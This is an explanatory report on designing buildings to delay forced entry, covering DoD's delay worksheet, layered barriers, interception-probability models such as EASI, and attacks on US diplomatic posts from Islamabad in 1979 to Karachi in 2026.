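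DoD gives contradictory instructions for gaps in the tables. In the chapter on the worksheet, it tells designers to use the figure for the next lower threat level, but in the chapter with the tables, it tells them to use the next higher one. Suppose a door has a delay of 20 minutes at Level II and five at Level IV, with no figure for Level III. The first instruction gives 20 minutes and the second gives five. The true figure is probably in between, since Level III attackers have better tools than Level II attackers but worse ones than Level IV attackers. Five minutes is the safer choice, and DoD describes using the higher threat level as always conservative.

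### A layer is worth its weakest element

A defense layer's rating is the lowest delay among its elements. DoD bases this rule on the assumption that attackers "will always be able to identify the weakest element in the envelope."

Even without plans, a large crowd can attack several elements at once and enter through whichever opens first.

For a large crowd, the rule may even be slightly optimistic. Suppose a layer has ten elements, all rated at 15 minutes, and each has a 10 percent chance of giving way sooner in a real attack. The worksheet gives the layer 15 minutes whether one element is attacked or all ten are. The layer has a 90 percent chance of holding that long if a small team attacks one element, but only about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) if a crowd attacks all ten and the results are independent.

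DoD requires a layer's four walls, floor, and roof or ceiling, and everything that passes through them, to meet the layer's delay rating. The site perimeter, which is usually a fence, is the exception.

A rating for one side also doesn't automatically apply to another. DoD lets designers use a wall material in a ceiling, for instance, but they must adjust the delay because working upward or downward takes a different amount of time from working sideways.

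The goal is a balanced layer, in which all the elements delay an intruder for about the same time. Making one element stronger than the others mostly wastes money.

### A worked example

Suppose a building's walls, door, roof and floor each delay the chosen threat for 15 minutes, but its ventilation louver delays it for only five. A secure room inside the building holds for 15 minutes on all six sides, including its door.

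| Delay in minutes | Original design | Stronger outer wall | Stronger louver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer wall | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Outer door, roof and floor | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Louver | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **Outer layer (lowest of the above)** | **5** | **5** | **15** |
| **Inner room** | **15** | **15** | **15** |
| **System (sum of the two layers)** | **20** | **20** | **30** |

Doubling the strength of the outer wall adds nothing to the total delay. Replacing the louver with one that holds for 15 minutes adds ten minutes, although the louver may be less than a hundredth of the building's surface. A 30-minute louver would add no more than that, because attackers could still get through another outer element in 15 minutes.

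Designers compare the total with the delay they need, which depends on how fast guards can arrive. If the total falls short, DoD recommends improving the element with the lowest delay first. It also says that improving the inner layers is usually more efficient because they are smaller. A building 40 meters square and 5 meters high has 4,000 square meters of walls, floor and roof. A room 10 meters square and 3 meters high has 320 square meters of walls, floor and ceiling, about a twelfth as much. In the example, though, the outer layer is cheaper to improve because only the louver needs to change.

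The worksheet also has a box for the attackers' escape time, which planners count when they need to stop a theft but not when the attackers aim to destroy the asset. *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007), a training text from Sandia National Laboratories, similarly has planners trace a thief's route both in and out. DoD notes that getting out will probably be much quicker than getting in, since the attackers can use emergency exits or the holes they have already made.

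### When two layers share a surface

The worksheet's addition is correct only if attackers have to get through both layers. Suppose the inner room in the example is on the top floor and has no ceiling of its own, only the building's roof. With the stronger louver, the two layers add up to 30 minutes on the worksheet. But an attacker who comes through the roof has to break only one 15-minute barrier, so the system provides 15 minutes of resistance.

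The general rule is to add up the delays along each possible route and take the smallest total:

system delay = minimum over all routes of (sum of the delays on that route)

If each layer completely encloses the next, this gives the same answer as the worksheet, because attackers can combine the weakest elements of every layer. For three layers with eight elements each, the worksheet then requires only 24 delay times to find the lowest total, instead of a comparison of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. The Sandia text estimates that a typical facility has hundreds of alternative paths to a target.

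DoD recognizes the problem of shared roofs and requires every pathway to provide the full system delay. A designer could meet this requirement by giving the room its own rated ceiling below the roof, which would restore the second layer. Service shafts can also run through both layers. DoD recommends an alarm or a barrier in any shaft big enough for a person, but only a barrier adds delay.

### Do the minutes really add up?

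Even when two layers are completely separate, the sum of their ratings may be too low. Laboratories test each product with a fresh team, whereas real attackers reach the second barrier after breaking through the first. By then they are more tired, their tools may be worn, and they have to bring the tools through the first hole. All of this should make the second layer last longer than its rating.

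Two layers probably also require more rests and tool changes than one layer does, and LPS 1175's working time counts none of them.

Wyss and Hendrickson, who worked at Sandia, criticized the traditional method of adding up task times for this reason. They wrote that it takes little account of uncertainty, complexity, or the efficiency people lose under stress and over consecutive tasks. Planners also tend to use worst-case times for each barrier, which makes the total highly conservative. This second criticism applies less to DoD's figures for Levels II and III, which already include allowances for awkward tools and unskilled attackers.

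The worksheet also leaves out the time attackers spend moving between barriers, which the older US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* included. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, attackers would need 40 seconds to cover the 60 meters from an outer wall to an inner room, so the omission is usually small. It is also conservative, because it understates how long attackers take.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Attackers who have just broken through one wall have had practice for the next, which matters most if both walls are built the same way. A large group can send fresh people to the second layer. A new tool that quickly defeats one barrier will probably defeat a similar one just as quickly.

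BRE Global favors layers in the foreword to LPS 1175, where it considers a 10-minute delay against toolkit F "more likely to be achieved" with two F5 layers than with one F10 product. The surrounding passage is about which ratings buyers will ask for, so this may be partly a prediction about the market. LPS 1175 rates one barrier at a time and makes no allowance for a second one behind it, so the comparison is not a test result.

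However, there is a statistical argument for BRE Global's preference. Suppose an F5 layer lasts either four or eight minutes, with equal probability, and an F10 product lasts either eight or 16. The F10 product falls short of ten minutes half the time. Two F5 layers fall short only if both last four minutes. If their results are independent, this happens a quarter of the time, so two layers halve the risk.

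The benefit disappears if the two layers' results always match, for example because both depend on the strength of the same team. Then both layers last four minutes in half of all attacks, and the risk is the same as with the single product. Two layers of different materials should do better, because the attackers are less likely to have the right tools and experience for both. DoD recommends laying out buildings so that attackers need several different tools and skills.

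Adding the ratings of separate layers probably gives a cautious estimate if the layers differ in construction and each rating is sound. The estimate is less reliable for two copies of the same wall.

The addition rule also doesn't apply to the layers within one wall. In Vicksburg, removing a single layer of plywood seemed to shorten a masonry wall's resistance time by far more than the plywood would have lasted by itself. Designers need a test of the complete wall, and can then enter the wall on the worksheet as one element.

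### Frames, anchors and the surrounding wall

A door's rating is only valid in a strong enough wall, and in a real building the designer has to provide one.

DoD therefore specifies doors together with their frames and walls. Its Level III door frame, for example, is for a reinforced masonry wall. The builder has to fill the frame with grout of a minimum strength and, if the wall goes up around the frame, tie the wall's reinforcing bars into it. For commercial windows, DoD requires the anchoring method in the window's certification. Bar grilles are only for concrete or masonry walls, and the designer has to choose them early because builders must cast them in during construction.

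The same reasoning applies to the parts of a door. DoD sees no value in making the door's surface stronger than the available locks and mounting hardware. It knows of no ordinary personnel doors rated against Levels IV and V, so it recommends several Level III doors in series, or a vault door. Attackers have to get through doors in series one at a time, so the delays add up even though the doors are all part of the same layer.

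Large vehicle doors are harder to match to a strong wall. For the two highest levels, DoD suggests separating the vehicle area from the asset with a barrier and counting the delay that barrier provides. The vehicle area can then serve as a place to detect intruders.

In an existing building, the structure and foundations may not be able to carry heavier walls. DoD's alternative is to add another layer inside.

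### Ventilation, utilities and roofs

DoD requires designers, wherever possible, to eliminate openings for air, water, cables and drainage or keep them below 96 square inches. The limit for long conduits can rise to 144 square inches, depending on their shape. Larger openings need a barrier. Where an opening passes through a secure wall, the barrier should provide as much delay as the wall.

These limits can conflict with the purpose of the opening. A grille in an air duct restricts the flow, and one in a drain can clog. DoD wants mechanical engineers to know about the limits while they can still adjust the airflow design, and it prefers several small pipes to one large one. A designer who leaves the limits until the end may have to choose between enough air and the planned delay.

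Because resistant windows are expensive, DoD recommends having as few as possible in any layer that counts toward the delay. At Level V, it wants designers to omit windows, make them too small for a person to fit through, or use slits less than six inches wide.

Roofs need to provide the same delay as the walls. DoD calls for concrete roofs at Levels III and IV. If an existing building has a light roof, DoD recommends moving the asset away from the exterior and building one or more layers around it. Designers also have to secure roof hatches, exterior ladders and fire escapes, and eliminate skylights or protect them with tested grilles.

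### Doors that must open from inside

Emergency exits are the hardest elements to fit into the worksheet, because people inside must be able to open them quickly in a fire. DoD requires its designs to comply with NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code, which sets rules for getting out of buildings, so a designer can't add a lock that traps the occupants.

For occupied areas, DoD accepts little delay at the exit and recommends a light industrial door with an intrusion sensor there, with forced-entry resistance farther inside. If the building in the example had such an exit, its outer layer would provide practically no delay. The system's total would be 15 minutes, all from the inner room, and improving the louver would no longer increase it.

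This works well if the inner room is a storeroom that people rarely enter. If people work there, they also need a way out, so the same conflict arises at the inner room. The designer could then put the asset in a smaller room or container within the workspace, or separate it from the people altogether.

DoD allows extra locks on an area's exits when the area is empty. The layer can then have a higher rating at night than during the day, much as a door can have two ratings under LPS 1175. A building occupied around the clock never gets the higher rating, so its designer should leave the extra locks out of the worksheet.

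The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides on protecting research reactors, lists personnel safety and balance between barriers among the principles of delay. Designers can satisfy both by planning the exits first and then deciding which layers can count toward the delay. If they leave the exits until last, the building could have a high total delay on paper but not meet the fire code.

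### From binding criteria to guidance

The previous edition of *Design to Resist Forced Entry*, dated March 4, 2020, replaced a military handbook from 1993. DoD issued it as part of the Unified Facilities Criteria, which, according to its foreword, applied to all DoD projects. The February 2026 edition is a Unified Facilities Supplement instead. According to its foreword, supplements are informational and bind a project only if the contract explicitly includes them.

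The change is not entirely consistent, because the 2026 edition still says that architects and engineers "must use this UFS" when designing buildings to resist forced entry. This may be a leftover from the 2020 wording. The Whole Building Design Guide's *About the UFC Program*, on the official website for these documents, explains that a supplement becomes mandatory when a policy, a contract or one of the binding criteria invokes it.

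The foreword doesn't explain why this document lost its binding status, but the change fits a wider reform. USACE's bulletin *Reformed Unified Facilities Criteria (UFC) and Modernized Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG)* (June 2026) reports that the military cut its 25 core criteria from 2,685 pages to 744 to reduce construction costs and follow the International Building Code more closely. ACEC's *Changes Looming with Military Facilities Design*, a summary of a webinar for engineering firms, says that the reform followed a 2025 memo from the Deputy Secretary and that the new supplement category was for supplemental information. The reason was therefore most likely administrative, and nothing in these documents suggests that DoD found a fault in the worksheet.

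DoD also turned its documents on gunfire and safe havens into supplements in 2026. The planning manual that assigns threat severity levels and levels of protection is still part of the binding criteria. A military project may therefore have to plan for, say, Level III attackers, even though the worksheet for checking whether the building can delay them is optional. A client who wants designers to use the worksheet should name the 2026 supplement in the contract.

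## From delay to interception by a response force

With its stronger louver, the building in the last example delays attackers for 30 minutes. Whether that is long enough for guards to intercept them depends on when the alarm sounds and how long the guards take to arrive.

*Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues at Sandia, 2013) describes physical security as a race that starts only when someone detects the attackers. Until then, they can in theory take as long as they like over each barrier, so the time they spend doesn't count as delay.

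Suppose the example building has a 15-minute outer layer and a 15-minute inner room, and guards need 12 minutes to reach it. If the alarm sounds when the attackers start on the outer layer, the guards arrive with 18 minutes to spare. If it sounds when the attackers start on the inner room, they arrive with three minutes to spare. If it sounds five minutes after that, the guards arrive two minutes too late.

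Rivera and colleagues define the critical detection point as the last moment at which detection still leaves enough time for the guards to intercept the attackers. In this building, it comes three minutes into the attack on the inner room. A sensor that triggers later can still record the break-in, but too late for the guards to prevent it.

### Four levels of protection

DoD's level of protection reflects how likely the response force is to intercept attackers before they compromise the asset. DoD sets a general goal for the delay and a requirement for detection, but does not give these likelihoods as percentages.

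| Level of protection | General goal for delay | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At least 1 minute | Sensors on all doors, windows and other openings that can be opened, with patrols or other procedures for the rest |
| Medium | At least 5 minutes | A complete ring of sensors covering every approach |
| High | At least 15 minutes | A complete ring, with two different kinds of sensor on every approach |
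| Very high | At least 30 minutes | The same as for high |

There is also a very low level, to which delay doesn't apply. The same four goals already appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Security Engineering Facilities Planning Manual* (2008).

The minutes apply to whatever threat severity level the planners have chosen.

Detection is weakest at the low level, because attackers who go through a wall may not trigger any sensor. A guard who passes each spot every 30 minutes has about a one in 30 chance of passing during a one-minute attack.

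### How much delay a site needs

DoD also has a rule that ties the required delay to the response time at the site. Planners ask the people who run and guard the site for the shortest and longest times the response force could take to reach the point where it would confront the attackers. For some assets, policy sets the response time.

If the response takes between 6 and 12 minutes, the rule gives these results:

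| Level of protection | Rule for the delay | Required delay | General goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | More than the shortest response time | More than 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Medium | More than the shortest response time | More than 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| High | More than the longest response time | More than 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Very high | 25 percent more than the longest response time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

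The rule and the goals give different results. At this site, a building with five minutes of delay meets the goal for medium protection but fails the rule. A building with 15 minutes of delay satisfies the rule for very high protection but has half the delay set by the goal. The 30-minute goal matches the rule exactly only where the longest response time is 24 minutes.

DoD describes its fixed times as "generalized goals" and tells planners they may have to adjust them if confident that real response times differ. This makes sense, but response times can change after the building is finished, for example if a guard post closes or traffic gets worse, and thickening the walls afterwards is expensive. Where the general goal is longer than the rule requires, the extra minutes provide some protection against such changes.

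The rule for low and medium protection is weak even when planners know the response times exactly. If responses are spread evenly between 6 and 12 minutes, a 7-minute delay satisfies the rule, but the guards would arrive in time in only one attack in six. Under the rule for high protection, they would arrive in time in every attack, provided that no response takes longer than the maximum planners used.

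Planners also need to know what a response time includes. The Department of Defense's 2026 guidance counts the time the force takes to reach the place of confrontation. The department's planning manual also includes the time to detect and assess the attack. If an operator spends two minutes checking the alarm and guards then drive for 12 minutes, the barriers have to hold for more than 14 minutes.

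The required delay determines where planners put the sensors. They start at the asset and work outward, adding up the delay each layer provides until the total reaches the required delay. DoD calls the layer where this happens the outermost defense layer, and the sensors go there. In the example building, the inner room alone provides the 15 minutes required for very high protection. If the longest response time were 20 minutes, planners would have to count both layers and put the sensors on the outer one.

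DoD also advises that detection should begin at the perimeter of the site or building. In the example, this would give the guards a head start of up to 15 minutes without any change to the walls.

### The probability of interception

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced a way to estimate the chance that the defenders win the race. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and "interruption" here means the same as DoD's "intercept". The method is simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. With a single sensor and perfect communication, it comes down to one multiplication:

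probability of interception = probability of detection × probability that the remaining delay exceeds the response time

Suppose the sensor detects 90 percent of attacks and the barriers hold for 15 minutes after the alarm. Response times are normally distributed, with an average of 12 minutes and a standard deviation of three minutes. Fifteen minutes is one standard deviation above the average, so the guards arrive in time after 84 percent of alarms. The probability of interception is 0.90 × 0.84, or about 76 percent.

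Now suppose the alarm sounds only after the attackers have spent five minutes breaking through the barriers. Ten minutes of delay remain, which is less than the average response time, and the guards arrive in time for only 25 percent of alarms. The probability of interception falls to about 23 percent, although the walls, guards and sensor quality are unchanged.

| Change to the first example | Probability of interception |
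|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks | 83% |
| The barriers hold three minutes longer, or the guards are three minutes faster on average | 88% |
| The alarm sounds five minutes late | 23% |

Adding more delay can never raise the result above 90 percent, because one attack in ten sets off no alarm at all.

The response force must also receive the alarm. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, multiplies the probability of detection by the probability of communication to the response force to get the probability of an alarm. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, includes in the probability of communication whether the guard interprets the alarm correctly. If communication succeeds 90 percent of the time, the 76 percent in the first example drops to 68 percent.

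### Several sensors on one route

When attackers pass more than one sensor, the order of the sensors matters as much as their quality. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) analyzes the case of a saboteur who crosses a fence and open ground, then goes through two locked doors to reach a vital component. The response takes four minutes on average, and each alarm has a 90 percent chance of reaching the response force.

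| Sensor | Probability of detection | Time the saboteur still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera over the open ground | 30% | 7.6 minutes |
| Outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes |
| Inner door | 97% | 0.1 minutes |

The probability of interception is only 35 percent, although two of the three sensors are excellent. When the sensor on the outer door raises the alarm, the guards arrive 24 seconds too late on average, and they arrive in time in only about one case in eight. The sensor on the inner door adds almost nothing. Most of the 35 percent comes from the poor camera, because it is the only sensor that gives enough warning.

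Bennett and Sasser then change one number at a time. A camera that detects 80 percent of intruders raises the result to 75 percent. With the original camera but a two-minute response, the result is 91 percent, because the alarm from the outer door now comes early enough for the response force to arrive in time.

The 91 percent figure applies if each alarm has a separate chance of getting through. Rivera and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes the probability of communication only once, which fits a system where a single fault could block every alarm. That version gives 88 percent.

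Rivera and colleagues also describe a pencil-and-paper method that ignores variation in the times and counts only sensors up to the critical detection point. With the original camera and response time, it would give 27 percent (0.30 × 0.90). EASI gives a higher figure because it accounts for the chance that guards are faster than average or saboteurs slower.

### When the delay is uncertain

The single-sensor example uses a delay of exactly 15 minutes, but attack times on one wall in Vicksburg differed by a factor of two. Suppose the delay is also normally distributed, with an average of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of four, and is independent of the response time. The difference between delay and response time then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 minutes, and the probability of interception falls from 76 to 65 percent.

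With the late alarm, the same uncertainty raises the probability of interception from 23 to 31 percent, because variation gives a response force that is expected to arrive too late a better chance of arriving in time. When the force is expected to arrive in time, variation lowers the probability.

Planners seldom have enough data to know the standard deviation. According to Rivera and colleagues, budgets and schedules often limit tests to six or fewer repetitions, and many tests have only one to three. To allow for highly capable attackers, some analysts halve the average time. In the example, this would leave 7.5 minutes of delay and a 6 percent probability of interception, while another analyst could calculate 76 percent for the same building.

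Adding up cautious estimates can also mislead, because the total depends on how many steps the analyst divides the attack into. Suppose a task takes ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes. Subtracting two standard deviations gives a cautious estimate of six minutes. If the analyst instead splits the same task into four independent steps, each with an average of 2.5 minutes and a standard deviation of one minute, subtracting two standard deviations from each step leaves half a minute per step, or two minutes in total.

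Rivera and colleagues propose using Bayesian statistics to combine the few test results with expert judgment. This gives a range of possible delays with a probability for each, so it shows uncertainty that a single worst-case figure leaves out. But when there are only two or three tests, the result still depends on the experts' judgment.

### False alarms

The formula assumes that guards set out as soon as the alarm sounds. In practice, someone may first check whether the alarm is real. If the check takes two minutes, only 13 of the 15 minutes remain, and the probability of interception falls from 76 to 57 percent.

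Guards check whether an alarm is real because false alarms can far outnumber attacks. A site with one false alarm a day and one real attack every ten years would have about 3,650 false alarms for each attack. The Department of Defense's planning manual suggests either sending people to every alarm or installing enough cameras to view every alarm zone. Cameras can also show how many attackers there are and whether they are armed.

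The two kinds of sensor that DoD requires at the higher levels can improve detection or reduce false alarms, depending on how the designer combines them. If each kind independently detects 90 percent of attacks, a system that raises the alarm when either one triggers will detect 99 percent, but with more false alarms. Requiring both to trigger lowers detection to 81 percent and makes false alarms much rarer.

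The less sensitive arrangement could still be better. The probability of interception is 68 percent if the guards trust its alarms enough to leave at once, compared with 62 percent for the more sensitive arrangement if they spend two minutes checking its alarms first.

### Guards who arrive but cannot win

A response force must defeat the attackers as well as arrive in time, so Rivera and colleagues multiply the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization, which is the chance that the force then wins the confrontation. If the guards win 80 percent of the confrontations they reach in time, the 76 percent probability of interruption gives a 61 percent probability of stopping the attack.

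Bennett and Sasser assume that the response force can at least hold up the attackers until reinforcements arrive. Designers who follow the Department of Defense's planning manual likewise assume that the response force can neutralize the threat. A building can therefore meet every delay requirement even if its response force is too small to stop the attack, such as two police officers facing a crowd of 200.

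One remedy is to measure response time until enough people have arrived to stop the attack. If the first patrol car arrives in six minutes but that force takes 25, the planner should use 25 minutes.

The chance that a response force defeats the attackers is harder to estimate than the chance that it arrives in time. Analysts use simulated combat, but Rivera and colleagues report considerable debate about whether the results are valid. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) is developing simulations of fights between attackers and guards at commercial nuclear power plants, partly to analyze whether a plant could reduce its security staff.

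### Who responds at an embassy

An embassy has less control over its response force than a military base or a power plant does. Article 22 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives the host state a "special duty" to take all appropriate steps to protect the embassy's premises against intrusion or damage, but it sets no response time.

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars the host state's police and soldiers from entering an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission, though they can clear the street outside on their own authority. If the ambassador and the police haven't agreed beforehand how consent will be given, the time needed to get it is part of the response time.

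The United States adds its own protection. The Congressional Research Service (2014) lists armed Diplomatic Security agents, hardened buildings, local guards whom the US trains or hires, and sometimes Marines. Local guards at the gate may be the first to see a crowd coming. Even if they can't stop it, their early warning could help as much as several minutes of delay.

Marine Security Guards train to respond to intrusions and riots, according to the Marine Corps Embassy Security Group's *What is MSG Duty*. They serve at 181 locations in more than 150 countries. The State Department has property in about 290 places, so many posts probably have no Marines, although the two counts may define a location differently.

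The Marine Corps Embassy Security Group (2024) describes the Marines' mission as protecting staff and keeping national security information from being compromised. They carry out the plans of the chief of mission, who directs them through the post's regional security officer. Because they are already at the post, they can respond very quickly. But protecting the people and information inside is a more limited task than dispersing a mob, and the embassy may still need the host government to disperse one.

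After the 2012 attack in Benghazi, the Marine Corps created a unit to reinforce its embassy guard detachments when the threat rises. The unit is based in Quantico, Virginia, so it can help a distant post only if the warning comes well before the attack. If it left after the alarm, it would arrive after a 60-minute door's rated time had run out.

A mob is easy to detect, so the outcome depends mostly on delay and response. Suppose an embassy would hold out for 15 minutes, and enough police would take 60 minutes on average to arrive, with a standard deviation of 20. They would arrive in time in about 1 percent of attacks. If the building could hold out for 60 minutes, they would arrive in time in half of attacks. If the host government were willing to send them only half the time, that would fall to 25 percent. An average of 60 minutes isn't especially pessimistic, since help has sometimes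 taken hours in real attacks.

### Safe areas for staff who have to wait

A safe area, a protected place inside the building where staff can wait for help, adds another layer between them and the attackers.

If the 15-minute embassy also had a safe area that held for another 60 minutes, and attackers could reach it only through the outer layer, they would need 75 minutes to reach the staff. With the same police response, help would arrive in time in about 77 percent of attacks, or 39 percent if the host government sent police only half the time.

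Staff also have to reach the safe area before the attackers get inside, so the outer doors are useful however long the police take to arrive. If getting everyone there takes eight minutes, an outer layer that holds for 15 minutes is enough, provided the alarm sounds when the attack starts. If it sounds ten minutes late, only five minutes remain, and some people will still be in the corridors when the doors give way.

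A safe area protects only the people who reach it and what they bring with them. Documents and equipment left in the offices have no more than the original 15 minutes of protection. If no help is coming, the extra hour only postpones the attackers' entry, so the staff also need a way out or someone outside who can negotiate for them.

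## Embassies under attack, and buildings that miss the standard

On November 21, 1979, a crowd stormed the US embassy in Islamabad after false reports that the United States was behind the seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca. More than 100 people took refuge in a vault on the top floor and waited for over five hours while the building burned beneath them. Nobody broke into the vault, and the people inside climbed out through a hatch onto the roof after most of the crowd had left.

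Four people died in the attack: a Marine who was shot on the roof, an American soldier in his apartment on the compound, and two Pakistani employees. The vault kept the crowd out for much longer than 60 minutes, the highest rating on the State Department's scale. It presumably had no forced-entry rating, since the department only began its program against mobs the following year. By the end, heat and smoke were probably more dangerous to the people in the vault than the crowd was.

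### Fire and smoke

At about 9:40 p.m. on September 11, 2012, attackers entered the US Special Mission in Benghazi, Libya. A security officer took Ambassador Christopher Stevens and Sean Smith, an information officer, into the safe area of the residence, behind a locked metal gate. The attackers did not get through the gate, but they set the building on fire. The officer lost both men in the smoke while trying to lead them out, and they died. A security team from a US annex about a mile away reached the compound less than an hour after the attack began. Early the next morning, mortar fire killed two more Americans at the annex.

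The gate did its job, but a safe area is useful only while people can breathe in it:

usable time = the smaller of (delay of the barriers) and (time until smoke or heat drives people out)

At the embassy with a 15-minute outer layer and a 60-minute safe area, police need 60 minutes on average to arrive, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Without a fire, the staff have 75 minutes, and the police arrive in time in about 77 percent of attacks. If smoke makes the safe area unusable 20 minutes after the attackers enter the building, the staff have only 35 minutes, and the police arrive in time in about 11 percent. Clean air or a second way out would improve the staff's chances in a fire, but a stronger door on the safe area would not.

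Forced-entry tests do not measure any of this, since smoke can come through a gap far too small for the test shape.

The review board that investigated Benghazi recommended better fire safety equipment for safe areas. The State Department was already paying for emergency exits under its program for upgrading existing compounds. According to GAO's *Diplomatic Security* (2014), the department allotted $24.9 million to exits in fiscal years 2009 to 2014, and $112.9 million to replacing forced-entry and ballistic-resistant doors and windows. A building needs far fewer exits than windows, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the department neglected exits.

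The Benghazi attack is weak evidence of how well rated doors work. An independent panel, whose findings GAO summarizes, concluded that the department had classed missions such as Benghazi as temporary, or redefined them in other ways, so that they did not have to meet the physical security standards.

### Crowds that stayed outside the main building

In the same week as the Benghazi attack, protesters breached the perimeter walls of the US embassies in Cairo, Tunis, Sana'a and Khartoum and caused extensive damage, according to GAO. In Tunis, the crowd burned cars on the compound and set fire to the American school nearby. The Tunisian president eventually sent his own guard to help, and no Americans died.

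Supporters of an Iraqi militia attacked the embassy in Baghdad in a similar way on December 31, 2019, two days after US airstrikes on the militia. They broke into a reception area at the edge of the compound and set fires there, but did not enter the main building. About 100 Marines flew in from Kuwait the same day. The crowd left on January 1, after militia leaders told it to withdraw.

The Marines arrived much faster than a unit from Virginia could have, because they were already in the region. The siege still lasted into a second day, far longer than any forced-entry rating covers. The embassy had several layers of protection and armed guards, and the crowd never tested most of the doors, so the outcome can't be credited to any one door's rating.

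### Karachi, March 2026

The best-documented recent attack by a crowd was on the US consulate in Karachi on March 1, 2026, the day after US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A rescue worker told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that 500 to 600 people had gathered outside by 6 a.m. (*Charred motorcycles and the smell of gunpowder*, 2026). Young people then climbed over the main gate, reached the driveway and smashed some windows, according to an AFP report published by EWN (*Hundreds try to storm US consulate in Pakistan's Karachi*, 2026).

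A protester told Dawn that young men were trying to break the consulate's bulletproof glass, without success, when they came under fire. This is the most direct public evidence from any of these attacks that a resistant part of a building held. But it comes from one unnamed witness, who gave no times and did not say what the men were using. Dawn's reporter saw protesters later that day with bamboo sticks and tree branches, which are much weaker than a test team's tools. "Bulletproof" describes resistance to gunfire, and the glass may or may not have had a forced-entry rating as well.

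The reports of smashed windows are consistent with this account. Some of the windows may have had no rating, and a rated window can crack badly without letting anyone through. None of the reports mentions a hole big enough for a person.

A senior police official, Irfan Baloch, gave a milder account in Fortune (2026). He said protesters attacked the perimeter briefly and smashed windows before security forces arrived and regained control. He said they also burned a nearby police post, but denied that any part of the consulate was on fire.

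Gunfire caused the deaths, which Dawn's *US Marines fired on protesters storming consulate in Karachi, US officials say* (2026) put at 11, although a provincial minister it quoted said 10. Two US officials confirmed that Marines had fired, but did not know whether the Marines had hit anyone or whether private guards and local police had also fired. A video appeared to show at least one protester shooting toward the consulate. Task & Purpose's *Marines opened fire after group attempted to storm US consulate in Pakistan* quoted another US official as saying that any shooting was justified because the consulate and the Marines had come under attack.

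In principle, a longer delay could have given the police time to disperse the crowd without shooting. Judging that would require knowing when people crossed the gate, when the shooting began and when police reinforcements arrived. The newspaper The News reported that a Pakistani investigation team was supposed to find out who had fired each shot and how such a large crowd had crossed several districts and entered the grounds. Officials expected a report within 15 days. The News later reported that the authorities had suspended or removed a few police officers but had still not identified those responsible for the deaths.

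The attack also shows that a crowd can seriously disrupt a post without taking it over. The consulate suspended operations, and The Express Tribune's *US to resume 'regular' Karachi, Lahore consular services from July 20* (2026) reported that regular consular services would restart more than four months later. The wider war probably contributed to the delay, since services in Lahore also stopped.

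### Attacks that did not depend on breaking a door

In December 2004, attackers ran past the barriers at the vehicle gate of the US consulate in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, while guards were inspecting a car, according to a 2008 GAO account. The strength of the consulate's doors made no difference there, because the gate had to open for normal traffic. In response, the State Department added fencing and a second gate, together called a man trap, at vehicle entrances.

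In 2005, after a review of the Jeddah attack, the State Department's Bureau of Overseas Buildings Operations began including man traps in new projects. According to GAO, the Overseas Security Policy Board did not approve a standard for them until 2010. During those five years, a building could have met every written standard without having a man trap.

Most of the attacks during the Iran war of 2026 also involved no attempt to break in. *Iran War Puts U.S. Diplomatic Missions in the Crosshairs* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), an excerpt from a news story, reports that officials considered these attacks the broadest and fastest wave of attacks on US missions since September 11, 2001. By March 20, missile and drone strikes had done limited damage overall and injured no US personnel.

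One of the more destructive attacks, a drone strike on the embassy in Riyadh, collapsed parts of the roof and contaminated other areas with smoke, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other strikes hit a helicopter landing pad at the Baghdad embassy and a parking lot next to the consulate in Dubai, according to *State Department orders drawdown at more Mideast diplomatic missions*, an Associated Press report published by AM 920 The Answer.

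Attacks also happened far from the war. On March 8, a device exploded near the consular entrance of the embassy in Oslo, and on March 10 someone fired at the consulate in Toronto, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). A forced-entry rating doesn't measure resistance to any of these attacks. Blast resistance might have mattered in Oslo, and the ballistic rating of the walls and windows might have mattered in Toronto.

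On March 17, the State Department ordered every US post in the world to review its security. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, this appeared to be the first such order to all posts since the war began.

### Why real attacks are poor tests of a rating

| Attack | How far the attackers got | What killed people | Evidence about a rated element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamabad, 1979 | Into the building, but not the vault | Gunfire and fire | The vault held for over five hours, but had no known rating |
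| Benghazi, 2012 | Into the residence, but not through the safe area's gate | Smoke, and later mortar fire | None, because the department had not required the site to meet the standards |
| Baghdad, 2019 | Into a reception area | Nobody died | None for the main building, which the crowd did not enter |
| Karachi, 2026 | Onto the grounds | Gunfire | One witness said that the glass held, but not for how long |

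To check a 15-minute rating against a real attack, an investigator would need to know which door or window the attackers chose, its rating, what tools they used, and when they started and stopped. Public reports of these four attacks don't include all of that for any door or window.

The people responsible for a building's security sometimes don't know how its doors are rated. During its 2014 review, GAO met a regional security officer, the official in charge of security at a post, who did not know how to determine the level of protection of a forced-entry and ballistic-resistant door.

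Attacks also end for reasons unrelated to the door. Suppose a crowd attacks a door rated for 15 minutes, then runs from gunfire after four. The door held for those four minutes, but a door rated for only five minutes should have held too.

The attacks that get a full inquiry are also unrepresentative. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security counted 336 attacks on US personnel and facilities from 1998 to 2013, according to GAO, and only 12 attacks since 1998 had led to an Accountability Review Board. By law, the Secretary of State convenes a board after serious injury, death or significant destruction. If a door holds and the crowd leaves, usually no board records how long it held. The State Department convened no board for the four embassies that crowds damaged in the week of the Benghazi attack.

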